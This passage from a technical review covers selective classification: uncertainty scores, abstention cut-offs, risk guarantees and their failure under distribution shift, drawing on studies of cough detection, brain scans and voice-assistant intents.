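Accuracy rose from 78.2% to 82.9% with temperature scaling, but raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 without scaling would have produced the same labels. Either change relabels 1,257 alarms as "not a cough", which removes about 917 false alarms but misses about 340 real coughs.

Those counts support the second explanation of the entropy result. Of the recordings with an original probability between 0.70 and 0.80, only 27% were coughs. The network greatly overestimated the chance of a cough, so recordings at 0.50 were probably coughs even less often. Entropy is highest at 0.50, so "not a cough" was probably a fairly safe answer for the recordings with the highest entropy.

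The researchers also report that, after recalibration, keeping the most confident half of predictions raised accuracy by more than 11 points "relative to baseline". With two classes, temperature scaling can't reorder the scores from a single pass, so something else must have improved the selection. If the baseline is the earlier 60.4% at the same coverage, the new labels explain most of the gain. They correct 577 more errors than they introduce, which is up to 9.5% of the predictions kept.

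If the baseline is the 78.2% at full coverage, the new labels alone cannot explain the result. Even if the kept half contained all 917 corrections and none of the 340 new errors, its accuracy would reach only 75.5%. The ranking must then have changed too, perhaps because the researchers measured confidence from the new threshold instead of from 0.5. Scaling each dropout pass before averaging can also change the ranking, but it has little effect when the passes agree.

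### Brain scans: a case where entropy worked

Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, used the same score, again with 20 passes, to decide which brain scans to pass to a radiologist. Each of the 7,200 images shows one of three types of tumour or no tumour. An early random split gave 98.9% accuracy, but nearly half of the images had a near-duplicate, so the networks had already seen close copies of many test images. Sharma then put each group of near-duplicates in a single set, with 4,979 images for training, 1,109 for validation and 1,112 for testing.

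On this split, a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) had an accuracy of 0.962 and a convolutional network (ResNet-50) 0.964, averaged over five training runs. Deferring the 5% of scans with the highest entropy raised both to 0.980. The transformer had misclassified about 38% of its 56 deferred scans, so deferral removed about 21 of its 43 errors.

Sharma's networks assign labels differently from the cough detector. They choose the class with the highest average probability, so a scan on the border between two classes has high entropy. The data were also more familiar, and the networks were more accurate.

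The study is weaker evidence for dropout than for abstention in general, because Sharma did not rank the scans by softmax response. The only dropout layers Sharma describes are in the small classifier at the end of each network, and dropout in that position added little in most of the text experiments. The low expected calibration error (ECE) in Sharma's abstract, 0.016 to 0.020, comes from a single forward pass after temperature scaling. Averaging the dropout passes gave an ECE of 0.070 to 0.074.

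Sharma had no scans from another hospital or scanner to test. The source data also lack patient identifiers, so slices from the same patient may be in both the training and test sets. Although the title mentions a threshold, the study chose the 5% of scans to defer by sorting the test set, so it doesn't show whether a fixed entropy value would defer a similar share of new scans.

### A cut-off that failed on the other half of the data

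Solkhan and colleagues tested a fixed cut-off for Mahalanobis distance rather than for a softmax or dropout score. They measured how far each recording's internal representation was from those of correctly detected coughs in the validation half. Among predicted coughs in the test half, this distance separated real coughs from false alarms with a ROC-AUC of 0.86. A cut-off that kept 90% of the real coughs removed about two thirds of the false alarms and raised precision from 60% to 80%, but the researchers needed the test labels to find it.

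The cut-off that they chose on the validation half did much worse:

| | Validation half | Test half |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 96.8% | 88.6% |
| Recall | 71.1% | 21.3% |
| F1 | 82.0% | 34.3% |
| Average distance of correctly detected coughs | 30.8 | 44.7 |

Both columns use a cut-off of 39.5. The halves came from the same collection and had the same share of coughs, so a change of microphone or environment does not explain the drop. The researchers attribute it to using the validation coughs twice, once to define the reference and once to choose the cut-off. Coughs used to define a reference are closer to it than new coughs are.

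The size of the effect is about what statistics predicts. Over the data used to fit the mean and covariance, the average squared Mahalanobis distance equals the number of features, d. For new data from the same source, if the features are roughly normally distributed and N examples define the reference, it is about:

average squared distance = d × N ÷ (N − d)

The average validation distance of 30.8 implies about 950 features. The test half had 1,899 correctly detected coughs, and the validation half presumably had about as many. With d = 950 and N = 1,900, the average squared distance doubles from 950 to 1,900, giving a distance of about 44. Solkhan and colleagues measured 44.7.

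Their conclusion that uncertainty settings do not transfer, even between two halves of one dataset, is too broad. Softmax response has no reference to overfit in this way, and a third set of recordings for choosing the cut-off would probably have avoided most of the loss. Separate evidence that settings fail to transfer between environments comes from the best temperature, which was 8.57 on Coswara but 3.62 on ESC-50, a cleaner collection of environmental sounds.

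### Coverage after a shift

Softmax and dropout cut-offs can still fail when the data distribution changes. Suppose uncertainty scores follow a normal distribution and a cut-off rejects 10% of inputs in the original setting. In a new setting, the same cut-off rejects almost 40% if the average score rises by one standard deviation, but only 3% if it falls by 0.6 standard deviations. The second case is more dangerous if the new inputs are also harder to classify, as with the clouded satellite images, almost all of which the classifiers accepted.

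*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* gives a reason for such failures. The methods it compares were designed to reject ambiguous inputs near the boundary between classes, but shifted inputs often land far from any boundary, where the classifier is confident, so the system does not reject them.

A new cut-off that rejects 10% of the new inputs can restore a system's coverage. Choosing it requires no labels, because coverage depends only on the scores. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) proves that a cut-off chosen on enough unlabelled data gives close to the desired coverage on further data from the same source. Khallaf and Sharoff also rejected fixed shares of the inputs in their tests on multilingual text.

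Restoring coverage does not restore the error rate. Suppose a system answers 90% of inputs in its original setting with 5% errors, but its classifier gets 30% of all inputs wrong in a new setting. If the system still answers 90 of every 100 inputs there, 20 of those answers are wrong, or 22%, even when every rejected prediction is an error. Real scores do worse than this ideal. In Rabanser's experiments, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below that of a perfect ranking as image corruption increased.

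A change in coverage can at least warn of a shift. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) computes a lower bound on coverage for familiar data and treats repeated drops below that bound as a sign of shift. This method can't detect a shift that makes the classifier less accurate but leaves its confidence unchanged.

### The guarantee and its assumption

Geifman and El-Yaniv give their guarantee in terms of a target error rate r and a small probability δ:

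probability that selective risk exceeds r < δ

The probability refers to the random choice of labelled examples that set the cut-off. If a trial cut-off accepts m of those examples and k are errors, the procedure finds the error rate b that solves:

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(m, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(m−j) = δ

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples from m. The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate is b, so a true rate above b would make so few errors very unlikely. With 1,000 accepted examples, no errors and δ = 0.001, b is 0.7%. The search tries about 13 cut-offs for 5,000 examples, and divides δ by the number of cut-offs to allow for the repeated attempts.

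Across 38 combinations of dataset, network and target, the error rate on test images never exceeded the bound. With a target error rate of 5% on ImageNet, the system answered 42.8% of the test images using VGG-16 and 48.8% using ResNet-50, a more accurate network.

The proof holds for any uncertainty score, and a poor score mainly reduces coverage. But the proof requires the labelled examples and all later inputs to be independent draws from the same distribution.

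*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) measured the effects of choosing a cut-off without a bound and of changes in the data. Without a bound, a developer might choose the loosest cut-off whose error rate on 200 labelled examples is within a 5% budget. In simulations where new data came from the same distribution, that cut-off exceeded the budget on the new data in 49% to 73% of trials, because the search favours cut-offs whose error rates on the labelled examples were low by chance.

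A certified cut-off based on the same binomial calculation never exceeded the budget in those trials, but it often accepted no examples. With 200 labelled examples and a 10% chance of failure, certifying a 10% error rate requires at least 73 accepted examples with no errors, and certifying a 5% error rate requires at least 149.

Zhou and Wang then simulated six groups of data with different error rates and scores. When they drew both the labelled examples and the test data from all six groups, the error rate at the certified cut-off never exceeded the 10% limit. When they set the cut-off on three groups and tested it on the other three, the error rate exceeded that limit in 27% of trials, although the certificate allowed this in at most 10% of trials.

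Fault detection on recordings of seven kinds of machine gave similar results. The budget was 40%, because the detectors were too weak for anything stricter. For three of the four scores, certified cut-offs exceeded this budget in 18% to 26% of trials when the machine types in the test were new, compared with at most 2% when they were not. Valves caused essentially all the failures. For one score, 63% of trials with valves in the test set exceeded the budget, and none of the trials without valves did.

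A cautious remedy is to compute a cut-off for each known group and use the strictest one. In the simulations, this reduced violations from 27% to 1%, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%.

### What data from the new setting can buy

Several methods relax the assumption that the data stay the same. They differ in the data they need from the new setting and in what they provide.

| Method | Data from the new setting | What must hold | What it offers |
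|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a fixed share | Unlabelled inputs | Later inputs resemble these | The chosen coverage |
| Adjust for label shift | Unlabelled inputs | Each class looks the same as before | Better choices, no guaranteed error rate |
| Reweight the old labelled data | Unlabelled inputs | Similar inputs are as error-prone as before | An error rate, or a refusal to certify |
| Certify a new cut-off | Labelled inputs | Later inputs resemble these | An error rate |
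| Audited conformal prediction | Labelled inputs | Later inputs resemble these | Sets of labels that usually include the right one |

Label shift is a change in how common the classes are, while each class looks the same as before. During a flu season, more recordings may contain coughs, but the coughs still sound alike. A new microphone is a different kind of shift. Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje (2018), in *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance*, start with calibrated probabilities and correct them for the new class shares:

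new probability of a class ∝ old probability × (new share of the class ÷ old share)

The new shares are unknown, so an older algorithm estimates them from a batch of unlabelled inputs. It starts with a guess, corrects the probabilities, uses their average as the next guess, and repeats until the shares stop changing.

Unlike temperature scaling, this correction can change how inputs rank by softmax response even with two classes. Suppose the positive class falls from half of the inputs to a third. Two inputs with positive probabilities of 0.60 and 0.45 have confidences of 0.60 and 0.55, so the second is more uncertain. After the correction, their positive probabilities are 0.43 and 0.29. Both predictions are now negative, with confidences of 0.57 and 0.71, so the first is more uncertain.

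Shrikumar and colleagues tested this change in class shares on film reviews and on photographs of cats and dogs. The table gives the share of positives found when the classifier abstains on 30% of the inputs and correctly labels 99% of the remaining negatives. Without abstention, the values were 0.357 for the reviews and 0.332 for the photographs.

| Score | Reviews, uncorrected | Reviews, corrected | Photographs, uncorrected | Photographs, corrected |
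|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.443 | 0.555 | 0.413 | 0.523 |
| Dropout variance, 100 passes | 0.463 | 0.575 | 0.375 | 0.452 |
| Score designed for this measure | 0.623 | 0.707 | 0.562 | 0.614 |

Correcting for the shift helped more than choosing between softmax and dropout. The score in the last row uses the calibrated probabilities to estimate how withholding each possible group of inputs would change the measure. Distance from 0.5 is a poor substitute for this score when the classes differ in size. If one input in ten is positive, a calibrated classifier with no information about an input gives it a probability of 0.1, not 0.5. The cough detector had a related problem because entropy, which it used for uncertainty, is highest at a probability of 0.5.

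Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, tested certified cut-offs on requests to a voice assistant, aiming for 90% of the answered requests to be answered correctly. When 30% of the requests matched none of the known intents, only 75.3% of the answers given under an old cut-off were correct. Reweighting with the true new shares raised this to 93.5%, but coverage fell to 45.5% of requests. With estimated shares, 68.7% of requests were answered and 86.7% of those answers were correct, which is below the target.

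They also simulated a shift in which the inputs looked the same but some confident, correct predictions became errors. Such a change can't be detected from unlabelled data. When it affected 5% of cases, a cut-off based on fresh labels restored precision to 91.3% at 51.7% coverage. At 10%, no cut-off passed, so the system abstained on every case.

The number of fresh labels needed depends mostly on how close the true error rate is to the limit. A developer needs 179 labelled examples among the answered inputs to have an 80% chance of certifying a 10% limit, with a 5% risk of a false certificate, if the true error rate is 5%. Certifying fifty groups separately requires 450 examples per group if the true error rate is 5%, and 13,407 per group if it is 9%.

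Reweighting also applies when the mix of inputs changes but the model is as likely as before to be wrong on any given kind of input. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) deals with this case and requires old labelled data, unlabelled new inputs and a known limit on how much more common any kind of input has become. Reweighting cannot correct for an entirely new kind of input, because the old data contain no examples of it.

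Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the data changed, but they need labelled examples from the new setting (200 to 5,000 in their tests). They use some of these examples to train a second model, the audit model, to predict where the old classifier fails. They use the rest to set a threshold for building a set of possible labels for each input, with larger sets where the classifier seems unreliable. On average, at least 90% of the sets contain the right label.

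In a test on tissue images, 90% of the images came from the hospital that supplied the training data and 10% from another. Ordinary conformal prediction also produced sets that contained the right label 90% of the time overall, but they missed it too often on images where the classifier was unreliable. The audit model reduced these misses without making the sets much larger on average, though it is harder to train well when labels are very scarce.

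Even with a 90% guarantee that prediction sets contain the right label, a system that answers only when the set has one label can get more than 10% of its answers wrong. Suppose a two-class system returns both labels for 60 of 100 inputs and a single label for the other 40, and 10 of the single labels are wrong. The right label is in 90 of the 100 sets, but a quarter of the system's answers are wrong.
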